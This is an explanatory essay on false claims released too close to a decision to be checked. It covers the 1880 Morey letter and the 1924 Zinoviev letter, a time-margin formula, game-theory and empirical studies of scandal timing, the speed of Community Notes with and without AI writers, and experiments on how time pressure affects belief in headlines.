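# Deception timed so that it cannot be checked or corrected before it does harm

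## How deadlines protect false claims from being checked

A last-minute deception is a false claim released so close to a vote, a trade or a payment that people act on it before anyone can check it and warn them. According to the National Park Service's *An 1880 "October Surprise"*, last-minute tricks in US presidential politics go back at least to 1844, when James K. Polk was accused of branding his slaves. Fraudsters use the same timing when they demand money within the hour. AI has made convincing fakes easier to produce, and AI systems are also new targets. People ask AI assistants about unconfirmed news, and AI agents (systems that take actions such as sending messages or moving money) receive urgent instructions that may be fraudulent.

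### The Morey letter

On 20 October 1880, thirteen days before the US presidential election, a small New York newspaper called Truth printed a letter bearing the name of the Republican candidate, James A. Garfield. The letter, supposedly written to H. L. Morey of an employers' association in Lynn, Massachusetts, defended the right to "buy labor where they can get it cheapest". Readers took this as support for Chinese immigration, which both parties had promised to restrict. According to History News Network's *The Phony Document that Almost Cost a President His Election*, Democrats handed out half a million copies in under a week.

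Garfield called the letter a forgery in private, but he wasn't sure. Staff sometimes wrote and signed minor correspondence for him, so he sent his secretary to Washington to search his files. On 22 October he sent a telegram, later printed in The Wilmington Post, authorising his party's national committee to denounce the letter. According to a court affidavit preserved by Georgia Historic Newspapers, Truth published a facsimile of the handwriting the same day and urged voters to ignore the denials and judge for themselves. The facsimile reached Garfield in Ohio on 23 October. He saw that the handwriting was not his and wrote out a reply, which newspapers across the country printed beside the forgery on 26 October.

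Garfield won by fewer than 2,000 votes out of nine million. He lost Nevada, and lost California by fewer than a hundred votes. It is hard to say whether the letter affected the national result.

Five things in this story can vary separately. The first is the claim, here that Garfield wrote the letter. The second is the decision point, after which an act based on the claim can no longer be easily undone. For a voter in 1880, it came when the ballot went into the box. The third is how long it takes to check the claim, and the fourth is how long a correction takes to reach the people deciding. The fifth is whether those people can take the act back once they learn the truth, which a voter can't do.

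It helps to define the claim narrowly, because related questions can take far longer to answer. Voters only needed to know whether Garfield had written the letter, and he established in three days that he had not. Who did write it is still unknown. Prosecutors accused Kenward Philp, a writer for Truth, and handwriting experts were still testifying in a New York court in the last days of October.

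### The time margin

The time margin is what remains of the time before the decision point once the check and the correction have taken their share:

M = D − (V + C)

M = D − V − C, where D is the time until the decision, V is the time needed to check the claim, and C is the time the correction takes to reach the people deciding. All three must be in the same units, with D and V counted from the moment the claim appears. If M is positive, the result of a check can reach people before they act. If M is negative, they will act uninformed even if everyone does the check properly.

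The Morey letter was published on 20 October, 13 days before the election (D = 13). Garfield saw the facsimile 3 days later (V = 3), and newspapers printed his reply 3 days after that (C = 3), which left M = 13 − (3 + 3) = 7 days. The National Park Service puts publication a day later and counts 12 days to the election, but it also concludes that the forgers broke the first rule of the October surprise, which is to leave the opponent no time to respond.

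The margin was negative in the British general election of 1924. On 25 October the Daily Mail published a letter in which Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International in Moscow, appeared to urge British communists towards revolution. The vote was on 29 October, so D was 4 days. The National Archives' *Cabinet committee statement on the authenticity of the Zinoviev letter* shows that by 4 November, ten days after publication and six days after the vote, ministers had been unable to reach a positive conclusion. They reported that no official had seen the original and that testing the important evidence would take time. V was therefore more than 10 days. Even with an instant correction, M was below 4 − 10 = −6 days.

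In both cases a denial came quickly but settled little. The University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter* documents that Zinoviev's telegram calling the letter a crude forgery reached the Trades Union Congress on 26 October. But he was an interested party, and the telegram proved nothing. Garfield's first denial had the same weakness, and *Truth* called him a liar. His handwritten reply worked better because readers could compare the two samples of handwriting on the page. V should run until somebody has evidence that would persuade the people deciding, which is usually later than the first denial.

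A negative margin does not measure how much harm the claim did. Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* that the Conservatives were always going to win the 1924 election, and that the letter damaged and humiliated Labour but did not cause its defeat.

A false claim can do harm even when its correction arrives before the deadline. The claim may influence several acts, each with its own decision point, and the correction may fail to persuade. News of the Morey letter reached Denver within a day. The local Democratic-aligned press had been stoking hostility to Chinese residents for months, and newspapers had been carrying Garfield's reply for five days when, on 31 October, a barroom assault grew into a riot. A mob burned Chinese homes and businesses, and a 28-year-old man, Look Young, died. History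 News Network's *A Mere Mass of Error* treats the letter as the trigger, though how much of the riot to attribute to it is a matter of judgement.

### Where the shortage of time comes from

Jonathan Swift wrote in 1710 that "falsehood flies, and the truth comes limping after it", a line that Taylor-Blake, in *Lie can go around the world . . . (1854)*, set beside an 1808 newspaper remark that a lie believed for only an hour may already have served its purpose. The 1808 remark is closer to the formula. Slow truth does little damage when the decision is slower still, and a liar who wants a negative margin can get one in three ways:

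- A fixed deadline, such as polling day or a market close, is set by an institution and known in advance, so the liar picks a release time that makes D small.
- A manufactured deadline, such as "pay within the hour", is the deceiver's own invention, and the true D may be days or may not exist at all.
- When the checkers are away, at night or over a holiday, D stays as it was but V and C grow.

A liar can combine a short deadline with a time when people who could check the claim are hard to reach, for example by inventing a one-hour deadline on a Friday evening. A public claim needs some time to spread before it can influence anyone, so the liar can't release it too late.

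In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the dangerous moments "decisional chokepoints", narrow windows in which people make irrevocable decisions. In their example from outside politics, a rival releases a compromising fake video of a top prospect just as a sports draft begins, and cautious teams pick other players. The teams may learn an hour later that the video was fake, but the picks stand, and the player may have lost millions of dollars.

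### Four levers

When there is too little time to check and correct a claim before someone acts on it, a defender can check faster, deliver the correction faster, delay the decision, or make the action reversible.

Checking a claim quickly depends heavily on records that already exist when the claim is made. Garfield's secretary could search his files because somebody had indexed them. The postmaster in Washington knew when his office had changed its cancelling stamps, so he could show that the one on the Morey envelope was not in use on the date the letter was supposedly posted. Narrowing the question also makes checking faster.

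Delivering a correction faster is partly a matter of transport. In 1880 Republicans hired a special train to rush Garfield's denial to California, and they pasted the word "forgery" over Democratic posters. It is harder to reach the people who saw the original claim. *Deep Fakes* cites a study of Facebook users in which those who had read a false story almost never read a fact-check of it. For such readers, there is no useful upper limit on how long a correction takes to arrive, whatever the average delay.

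Moving the decision point means postponing the act. Nobody could postpone the 1880 election, but a company that has set its own deadline for signing a contract can usually extend it. If the deadline is manufactured, the defender may only have to notice that nothing bad happens when it passes.

Making the act reversible gives people longer to undo it easily without delaying the act itself. If a buyer signs today but can cancel for a week at no cost, the decision point falls a week from today, so D increases by seven days. However, the other party bears the uncertainty during that week, and will often want payment for it or refuse the arrangement.

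### Holds, timeouts and independent channels

The usual way to postpone an act is a hold, a deliberate delay that lets a check finish first. A hold has to last at least V + C − D, the size of the shortfall. This is practical when V is short and fairly predictable, but it would not have worked in 1924. Delaying the election by six days would have given voters only an inconclusive committee report. The trade union delegation that investigated in Moscow did not publish its finding of forgery until May 1925, and even then The Times rejected it.

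Checks can overrun, so anyone who sets up a hold also needs to set a default for when the review time runs out without a decision. The act can go ahead, be refused, or stay on hold, and a liar can exploit each of these defaults. If acts go ahead by default, a liar who wants the act only has to outlast the reviewer. If acts are refused by default, a liar who wants to block a legitimate one can raise a doubt that takes too long to resolve. An open-ended hold has much the same weakness as refusal, and it also lets everyone avoid responsibility for saying no. Elections already have a default, since voting goes ahead on the day regardless of what has been checked.

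An out-of-band check uses a channel that the sender does not control, such as a phone number already on file. The Morey case shows why that independence matters. The postmaster in Lynn questioned his clerks and carriers and looked in the city directory, none of which the newspaper *Truth* controlled, and within days he reported no trace of any H. L. Morey.

The court in New York had to rely on the newspaper Truth to supply the original letter. On 28 October Joseph Hart, one of the paper's owners, at first refused to produce the letter or name the friend who had it, and the judge committed him for contempt. Hart then brought the letter without its envelope, and said that fetching the envelope would take him five hours. He may have had honest reasons, but when a check depends on the sender, the sender can decide how long it takes.

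An independent check may not produce an answer, and an open enquiry can attract new falsehoods. Reporters who went to Lynn found people who claimed to know Morey and produced more letters from him, which also needed checking. In 1924 the Cabinet committee complained that those holding the press copy of the Zinoviev letter had not asked government departments what they made of it. Asking would have been easy, but it might not have settled much, since the Foreign Office itself had only a copy.

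### Late claims that are true

The main difficulty with all these defences is that honest people also bring urgent news at bad moments. President Lyndon Johnson announced a halt to the bombing of Vietnam days before the 1968 election. The press and the public saw it as an attempt to influence the vote, and the other party had almost no chance to respond, but the halt was real. Voters who ignored all news from the last week of the campaign would have missed an actual change in the war. Even Garfield, the person best placed to know whether the letter was false, hesitated for three days because he could not rule out that it was genuine.

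Waiting for the check to finish can also do harm. Garfield's opponents used his silence as evidence of guilt, and one Republican complained that the party had gone from certain victory to "great doubt" through the stupidity of its leaders. A firmer denial on the first day might have limited the damage, but if the secretary had then found a copy in the files, the denial would have ruined Garfield.

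A hold is worthwhile, roughly, when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × K, where p is the chance that the claim is false, L is the loss from acting on a false claim, and K is the cost of delay if the claim is true. This assumes that the check will settle whether the claim is true before the hold ends. If acting on a false claim would cost $50,000 and a day's delay would cost $1,000, the hold is worthwhile once the chance that the claim is false passes about 2%. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would be about 98%.

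Some alarms are at that second extreme. In early 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile. But people who made a habit of waiting for confirmation would still be in the open if a real missile came.

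## Judging how suspicious a late claim is

To decide whether a hold is worthwhile, you need to estimate p, the chance that the claim is false. Timing is one source of evidence. Liars have a reason to speak late that honest people usually lack, so a claim made just before the decision deserves more suspicion than the same claim made a month earlier. How much more depends on how often honest people also speak late and how liars respond once they expect suspicion.

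### The bombshell model

Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018), in *When to Drop a Bombshell*, set the problem up as a game between a sender and an audience. In their main application the sender is a politician's opposition, the audience is the typical voter, and the bombshell is damaging material about the politician. They call the sender "good" if the scandal is real, meaning that scrutiny would tend to confirm that the politician is unfit for office, and "bad" if it is fake. The labels have nothing to do with motive, since both types want the politician to lose. The game runs like this:

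1. The voter starts with some belief that the politician is unfit.
2. At a random time, the sender may come into possession of the material. Nobody else sees when this happens, or whether it happens at all.
3. The sender can release the material at once, wait, or never release it.
4. Release starts public scrutiny, and the voter gradually learns whether the scandal is real. The earlier the release, the more the voter knows by election day.
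5. At a fixed deadline, the sender's payoff is however strongly the voter believes that the politician is unfit.

Whether a scandal is real or fake, its sender wants the voter to believe it as much as possible on the day it appears. But scrutiny helps the sender if the scandal is real and hurts the sender if it is fake.

In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour, senders with real scandals release them immediately, and senders with fakes release theirs later on average. A new scandal's credibility falls as the election approaches, just fast enough to cancel the benefit of facing less scrutiny. Two simpler patterns would be unstable. If real and fake scandals came out at the same times, the voter would learn nothing from the date. An early release would then be no more credible than a late one, so a sender with a fake would hold it back to avoid scrutiny. If only real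 scandals came out in March, the voter would completely believe any March scandal, and senders with fakes would want to release theirs then too, unless they expected the scrutiny still ahead to expose them.

Some fake scandals are never released. If all of them were, silence would count neither for nor against the politician. Because the latest scandals are disproportionately fake, they would then hurt the politician less than silence would, and their senders would do better to keep quiet.

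In other equilibria, even senders with real scandals avoid certain dates because the voter would think the worst of anything released then. Gratton and colleagues rule these equilibria out with a standard assumption about how people interpret unexpected moves, but fakes still come out later than real scandals in all of them.

### A worked campaign

One version of the model allows scrutiny to debunk a fake conclusively but never to prove a scandal real. Gratton and colleagues graph it for a campaign that starts with even odds that the politician is unfit. With their numbers, material has a 63% chance of reaching the sender before the vote, and a fake released on the first day has an 86% chance of exposure by polling day. Putting these values into their formulas gives the following beliefs:

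| When the scandal comes out | Voter's belief, on that day, that the politician is unfit |
|---|---|
| In the first 46% of the campaign | 100% |
| Halfway through | 81% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 43% |
| At the last moment | 34% |
| Never | 34% |

Senders with fakes release nothing in the first 46% of the campaign, because exposure is too likely. Only 28% of bad senders release anything before the vote, although 63% have something to release.

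The last two rows are the same, so a last-minute fake achieves no more than saying nothing when the voter reasons this well. Fakes help their makers only when voters discount late scandals less than they should, which real voters may well do.

Faster debunking makes bad senders wait longer and release less often. Counting the fakes exposed before polling day would miss most of the late ones. In the worked campaign, the scandals most likely to be proved fake in time are those released about two-thirds of the way through. Later releases contain a higher share of fakes, but there is less time to expose them.

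The prediction can fail if the sender is willing to gamble. The model assumes that each extra point of belief is worth the same to the sender, but an opposition that is far behind may gain nothing from anything less than a huge swing. It might then release a fake early, accepting a high risk of exposure for the chance of being believed completely. Fakes do sometimes come out early. Gratton and colleagues give the example, in a 2016 draft, of CBS broadcasting documents about George W. Bush's military service almost two months before the 2004 election. Twelve days later, CBS reported that its source had lied.

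### Real and fake presidential scandals

To test the model, Gratton and colleagues used Nyhan's (2015) list of US presidential scandals from 1977 to 2008, compiled from the Washington Post. They kept only first terms that ended with the president running for re-election, which left 15 scandals and five presidents, from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush.

They then sorted the scandals into real and fake using later newspaper coverage (up to 2016), court decisions and scholarly books. A scandal counted as real if later evidence conclusively confirmed wrongdoing, or other damaging conduct, by the president, close family or political associates, and as fake if somebody won a libel case over it or every politician involved was cleared. One scandal, over loans to Iraq by an Italian bank, met neither definition. They classified it as real and found that classifying it as fake didn't qualitatively change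 the results.

Most of the fake scandals appeared in the three months before the election, while the real ones were scattered across the term. Holden's article in UNSW's *Vital Signs* names two of the late fakes: the October 1980 claim that Carter's brother Billy was a Libyan agent of influence, and the 1996 claim that Bill Clinton's White House had improperly obtained FBI files on its opponents.

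The statistical support is weak. Over whole terms, a difference in timing this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time even if real and fake scandals followed the same schedule. Over the last 60 weeks before the election, the figure drops to 0.3%, but that calculation uses ten scandals divided among three time periods, and a couple of different coding decisions could change it a lot.

Nyhan's dates are also a problem, because each scandal is dated to the first front-page Post story that called it a scandal in the headline or in the reporter's own voice, which can be long after the news broke. The Post ran almost 200 reports on Whitewater, a controversy over the Clintons' property investments, between October 1993 and June 1994 without using the word "scandal". Some scandals that look like late releases may be old stories that had finally become big enough for the label.

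Coding a scandal years later can draw on much more evidence than voters had. But it records what investigators eventually concluded, while the model is about what the sender knew at the time. The coding therefore puts somebody who sincerely believed an allegation that investigators later rejected in the same category as a forger. It also depends on how thoroughly people investigated. An allegation made in October against a president who loses in November may get less investigation than one made in his first year, which makes conclusive proof less likely even if the allegation is true.

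Even if the coding is right, the pattern doesn't show that anyone deliberately held back a fake scandal. Editors might accept weaker stories as an election approaches and readers become more interested. Garz and Sörensen (2021) found that German newspapers covered government scandals more heavily as national elections drew near, which fits either explanation. The best argument for strategic delay is that a general rise in interest should also make real scandals more common near the election, and in the US data it didn't.

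### Share flotations

Gratton and colleagues ran a second test on companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Investors study a company's prospectus between the announcement of the sale and the start of trading. A company that privately expects to do badly should prefer this period to be short, because investors then have less time to find out.

The data covered US flotations from 1983 to 2016. A company counted as good if its shares beat the market in the years after trading began, and as bad if they didn't. When performance was measured over five years (403 companies), the bad companies tended to have chosen shorter gaps, as the model predicts. When it was measured over three years (529 companies), the gaps again differed between the two groups by far more than chance would explain. However, the model also requires the odds that a company is bad to fall steadily as the gap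 gets longer, and the three-year data did not meet that requirement.

This sample is far larger than the 15 scandals, but it is less directly about deception, because a company that disappoints its shareholders has not necessarily hidden anything. A company that is short of cash may also have to go public quickly, and then do badly for the same reason. Gratton and colleagues accept that they cannot separate this from deliberate haste.

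### Putting a number on suspicion

Suppose that 20% of scandals are fabrications, and that half of the fabrications and a fifth of the genuine scandals come out in the last week before a vote, so a fabrication is 2.5 times as likely as a genuine scandal to come out then. Out of 100 scandals, 10 of the 20 fabrications and 16 of the 80 genuine scandals would come out in the last week. So 10 of the 26 last-week scandals, or about 38%, would be fabrications.

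The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after seeing the date = odds before × likelihood ratio = (0.20 / 0.80) × 2.5 = 0.625

and odds of 0.625 correspond to a chance of 0.625 / 1.625, or 38%. The likelihood ratio of 2.5 is made up for the example, and 15 presidential scandals are nowhere near enough to estimate the true one. If it were 5, the answer would be 56%. The starting figure of 20% must also leave timing out of account, or the lateness gets counted twice.

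At a 38% chance of fabrication, the late scandal is still more likely to be genuine than not, but the increase from 20% can change whether a hold is worthwhile. Under the rule for holds, a 20% chance justifies one only if acting on a false claim would do more than four times as much harm as delaying a true one. At 38%, it would only have to do about 1.6 times as much harm.

Now suppose that the scandal breaks five days before the vote and that a fabrication has a 30% chance of being exposed each day. The chance that a fabrication survives all five days is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If nobody has refuted the story by then, the odds that it is fabricated fall to 0.625 × 0.17, or roughly 0.105, a chance of about 10%. Three days without a refutation are enough to bring the chance below the original 20%. If the story breaks on the eve of the vote, there is no time for anyone to refute it, and the chance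 stays at 38%.

All of this depends on somebody checking. If the daily chance of exposure were 5% instead of 30%, five days without exposure would lower the chance of fabrication only from 38% to 33%. If the time margin is negative because no check can finish before the vote, the absence of a refutation is no evidence. British voters were in that position with the Zinoviev letter in 1924.

The constant 30% is also a simplification. The easy checks usually come first, so a fabrication that survives the first two days is probably harder than most to expose. Later quiet days should therefore count for less than they do in the formula.

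### Honest people who speak late

The likelihood ratio is an average over many senders, and it can be badly wrong for a particular one. Eleven days before the 2016 US presidential election, FBI director James Comey announced that the bureau was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He wrote that his staff had briefed him on the new material only the day before. Critics replied that the FBI had had access to the emails for weeks. Nothing came of the reopened case, but that doesn't show that Comey chose the date to hurt Clinton, and UNSW's article says there is no suggestion that he did.

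Three weeks before that, the Washington Post had published a genuine 2005 recording of Donald Trump talking crudely about women. The Post said it had obtained the unedited video only hours before publishing, so the newspaper had not delayed, though whoever supplied the video may have. A true story can therefore be deliberately timed even when the publisher acts promptly, because its source may have held the material for years.

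This suggests asking when the sender got the evidence, as well as when the public saw it. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) analyses a sender who receives one piece of genuine evidence, at a random time, about a situation that keeps changing. If the audience can verify the evidence's date, the sender discloses favourable evidence at once, because waiting cannot make it look fresher. Otherwise, the sender may hold it back and release it later as if it were new. The model excludes forgery, so it doesn't directly cover fabrications. Still, a source who can prove that a document reached them yesterday has explained the lateness. The likelihood ratio for that source is then close to 1, and the chance of fabrication returns to about 20%.

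A source can also mislead with the truth. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models a sender who cannot lie but can report good news promptly and bad news slowly. The sender's best strategy is to report just enough bad news to keep the audience listening and spend the rest of its effort on good news. This works on an audience that keeps believing the last report it received, though one that questioned the sender's silences would be harder to steer. So even when a late claim checks out, it's worth asking what the same source has been slow to report.

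A late claim is also less suspicious if others can easily check it. The New York Times published details of Trump's tax payments on 27 September 2020, two days before a televised debate and more than five weeks before the election. Holden thought somebody had probably planned the date around the debate, but he took the lead time as a reason to trust the report, since other people could show fairly quickly whether the figures were right.

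### What happens when everyone is suspicious

Senders adjust their timing in response to suspicion, so a likelihood ratio measured in past elections may not hold in the next one. If voters ignored every new allegation in the last seven days of a campaign, a fabricator would aim for the eighth day before the election, and allegations made that day would become more suspicious. Discounting allegations gradually as the election approaches is harder to exploit, because there is no single date on which a lie suddenly becomes worthwhile.

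There is slight evidence that the public already discounts late scandals. In their 2016 draft, Gratton and colleagues found that scandals near the end of a president's term had less immediate effect on approval ratings than scandals in the middle. But scandals at the start of a term also had less effect, which suspicion of last-minute tricks can't explain.

This suspicion also falls on honest people who come forward late. In the worked campaign, a voter who hears of a real scandal at the last moment is 34% confident that it is real, the same as for a fake, because the voter cannot see that the sender had no earlier opportunity. A witness who comes forward on the last day therefore needs evidence that others can check within hours, such as a document with a verifiable date. Without it, a careful voter is right to give the testimony less credit, even though that will sometimes mean doubting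 a true account.

### Announcements timed for low attention

An accuser needs people to hear the accusation, and so has to accept some scrutiny. Companies often want bad news about themselves to go unnoticed, and people have long suspected them of announcing it when nobody is paying attention. Whether companies do this and whether it works are separate questions.

Simmons (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, describes a study of more than 120,000 quarterly earnings announcements from 2000 to 2011 by the accounting researchers Ed deHaan, Terry Shevlin and Jake Thornock. Earlier studies had inferred attention from how fast share prices moved, but these researchers measured it more directly, by counting news articles, downloads of company filings and Google searches, and by timing how long analysts took to update their forecasts. Attention fell after trading hours and on days when many companies reported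 at once. It was no lower on Fridays, and by one measure it was slightly higher.

Companies nevertheless released worse news, relative to forecasts, at all three times. Those that chose Fridays seem to have relied on a trick that no longer worked. After the market closed on a Friday in March 2012, Groupon announced a larger loss than it had first reported, and its shares were down 9% within an hour. According to DeHaan, managers still try because moving an announcement takes very little effort, so even a small chance of success makes it worthwhile.

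Bad news seems to draw less reaction when it is released on a busy news day. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* studies US companies that disclosed data breaches between 2008 and 2018, and uses the Wall Street Journal to measure how busy the business news was. Companies announced 4.44% more breaches on days when the news was predictably busier by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation). This tendency was stronger for severe breaches and for those with internal causes. The median company lost an estimated $347 million in market value after announcing a breach on a day with average news, compared with $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier.

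The difference in market value is large, but if companies announce only about 4% more breaches on busier days, most of the breaches announced on those days would have come out then anyway. Observers therefore have little reason to accuse any particular company of hiding bad news. The earnings researchers ran into the same difficulty, because companies change their reporting dates so often for innocent reasons that a deliberate change doesn't stand out.

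Crowded news affects accusations differently. In the *Online appendix for Scandal Potential*, Nyhan uses natural disasters and other tragedies, which nobody can schedule around a scandal, to isolate the effect of busy news. Each extra minute that the main television bulletins gave to their first three stories lowered the chance of a new presidential scandal that week by about half a percentage point, which is substantial given that his main list has only 28 scandals in 32 years. In a busy week, reporters have less time to check a fake scandal, but they are also less likely to run it.

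Releasing news at a quiet hour can also be responsible. In October 2012, a financial printer accidentally filed Google's disappointing results in the middle of the trading day instead of after the close. People sold in reaction to the headlines, and the shares lost $22 billion in value within minutes, before trading stopped. If the report had come out as planned, investors would have had time to read it first.

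## Working out whether a check can finish in time

Whether checking a late claim can help depends on the time margin, M = D − V − C, so you need a number for each part. When the deadline is fixed, D is usually easy to find because the institution publishes it. You have to estimate V and C from experience with similar claims. For false posts on social media, researchers have measured how long corrections take.

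### How long corrections take

Professional fact-checkers usually need days. For the 2022 US midterm elections, *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a median of four days between when a misleading narrative first appeared and when an institution fact-checked it. During the 2021 Indian state elections, WhatsApp users could send suspicious messages to a tipline for checking. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) gives an average of 2.92 days from the first tip about a claim to the published check. About 94% of checks took four days or less, though some took weeks.

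The social network X relies on its users instead. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. A correction is therefore delayed until somebody writes it and enough people rate it.

Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, timed notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. Posts that got a helpful note got it after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours because some notes arrive extremely late. Notes that were rated helpful reached that rating a median of 6.2 hours after they were written. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports medians of 10.4 hours for a note to be written and 7.2 hours for it to be rated, while *Better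 with Experience* (2026) puts each stage at between six and seven and a half hours.

These medians exclude the many notes that never appear. Raters reached a verdict on only 11.5% of the notes in Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts for which somebody had proposed a note in spring 2023. Only 16.9% ever displayed one, and half of those took more than about 23 hours. So roughly 8% of the posts had a visible note within 23 hours. Some of the others didn't need one, but using 15.3 hours to calculate the margin would still wrongly assume that a note is certain to come.

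The first objection to a false post usually appears much sooner. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the first fact-checking reply came after a median of six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours before anyone wrote a note. But anyone can reply, and a reader can't easily tell a good objection from a bad one. Like Garfield's first denial of the Morey letter, a quick reply settles little, so V does not end when it appears.

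### What AI drafting changes

AI can make the writing stage very short. *Verify as You Go* (2026) describes a browser extension that searches for evidence and judges a claim in 8 to 17 seconds. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, although people still do all the rating.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these systems at SpaceXAI for X, and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that raters found helpful. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. The number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. Since the 15.3-hour median covers notes from before then, the typical delay may now be shorter.

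The AI writer still depends on people to flag posts and to rate its notes. It learns about a post when users request a note or reply with something like "is this true?" In the broadest feed of such posts, the median post was already 185 minutes old when it reached the AI, though a tenth arrived within nine minutes of being posted. In the narrowest feed, which contains the posts with the most requests, the median age was about ten hours. A submitted note then needs around ten ratings before X will show it.

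Starting late can also slow the rating. In a field test by Li and Bakker (2026), *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, AI-written notes that earned helpful status took a median of 7.38 hours to do so, compared with 5.90 hours for human-written ones. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.054), and Li and Bakker point out that AI writers submit later and so collect fewer ratings. Lower quality doesn't seem to explain the delay, since raters judged 1.12% of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of the human ones.

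Laprevotte argues that rating is now the main bottleneck. X's scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings, even when those ratings are good. Laprevotte looked at older notes that would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality, and found that 44% got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day, so waiting longer would not have helped them.

Laprevotte's alternative is to publish a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. When both methods published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. The rule made it harder for a hostile account to suppress a good note, but easier for a group to push through a bad one. Five established accounts could promote 17.7% of the notes they targeted, up from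 4.0%. Requiring less evidence for a correction makes corrections faster, but it also makes it easier for liars to publish false ones.

### How many people see the claim first

Even when the margin is positive, most of the audience may see the claim before the correction arrives. Suppose that half of the remaining exposures happen in every period of h hours. After h hours half are still to come, after 2h hours a quarter, and after L hours a fraction 2^(−L/h). If L is the total delay before the correction appears (V + C), then:

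share of exposures before the correction = 1 − 2^(−L/h)

If the correction arrives after L = 15 hours and the remaining exposures halve every h = 5 hours, they halve three times before it arrives. One eighth are left, so 87.5% of exposures come before the correction.

Those inputs are close to values measured on X. In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) found that notes took 15.5 hours on average to appear, while half of all retweets came in a post's first five hours. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) reported a half-life of 5.75 hours for reposts and found that only 13.5% of helpful notes appeared within that time. The table applies the formula to several measured values.

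| Delay (L) | Half-life (h) | Share before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3 hours, the median for a first helpful note | 5.75 hours, for reposts | 84% |
| 6.2 hours, the median for rating alone | 5.75 hours, for reposts | 53% |
| 15.3 hours | 79.5 minutes, for views of an ordinary post | Over 99.9% |

The second row shows roughly what AI drafting could achieve if it produced a note the moment a post went up and rating took as long as it does now. More than half of the exposures would still happen before the note appeared. The gain might be larger, because Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes written sooner after a post also tend to get through rating faster. For three-quarters of the exposures to happen after the note appeared, drafting and rating together would have to take less than about two hours and 25 minutes.

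The half-life in the last row comes from *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023), which is based on repeated view counts of about 5,000 posts. Most posts on X reach very few people, though, and the repost figures suggest posts that attract notes stay active longer.

The formula tends to overstate the damage at long delays. Renault and colleagues found that 80% of retweets had happened after 16 hours, while the formula with h = 5 gives 89%. The half-life of real sharing gets longer over time, so more sharing happens late than the formula predicts. If you have the actual sharing curve for similar posts, it's better to use that.

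Combining the four-day delay of a professional fact-check with the half-life of a single post would also be wrong. A false story can reappear in new posts for weeks, so a check that misses the first post may still be in time for later ones. For a story like that, h should describe the spread of the whole story.

A deadline changes the calculation again, because exposures after the decision can't affect it. Suppose that people decide 20 hours after a post appears, with L = 15 and h = 5 as before. By then 94% of the exposures have happened, and 87.5% happened before the correction. So although the correction arrives five hours before the decision, about 93% of the exposures that could affect the decision happened without it.

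### What hurry does to judgement

People who see a claim before its correction have to judge it for themselves, often quickly. Hurry might make them worse at telling true claims from false ones, or it might make them more willing to believe any claim. Suppose a person with enough time accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. If they accept 60% and 40% when hurried, they have become worse at telling the two apart, though with equal numbers of each they still believe half of what they read. If they instead accept 80% and 42%, they can tell the two apart about as well as before but believe more of both. Advice to be more sceptical would suit the second case, but in the first it would make the person reject even more true headlines.

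*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to separate these effects. In it, 760 American Democrats and Republicans each judged whether 32 headlines were true, and received a small bonus for each correct answer. Half of the headlines were true. About half of the participants had six seconds per headline and the others had no limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it, a difference of about one headline in 32.

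People scored 1.17 for telling true from false with the time limit and 1.44 without it, where zero means guessing (95% interval for the difference: 0.18 to 0.34). The tendency to answer "true" hardly differed (a shift of 0.05, interval −0.02 to 0.13), and both groups leaned towards answering "false". The time limit was mild, since people in a pilot study with no limit took a median of 6.9 seconds.

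*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) tested how people judge headlines when they are rushed and distracted. It had 1,635 participants, 623 of whom took a preliminary test with politically neutral headlines. In the main experiment, one group judged each of 16 political headlines within seven seconds while memorising a pattern of dots, then judged it again with no time limit and no pattern. On the second judgement, the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third, while belief in true headlines barely changed (the difference between the two effects was 0.36 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.52). Thinking for longer didn't make people more partisan.

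*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. For two weeks, 110 people judged fresh headlines on their phones, some of which an AI model had altered to make false. When participants had only seven seconds to read each headline, but unlimited time to judge it, they rated false headlines 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Ratings of true headlines didn't change significantly.

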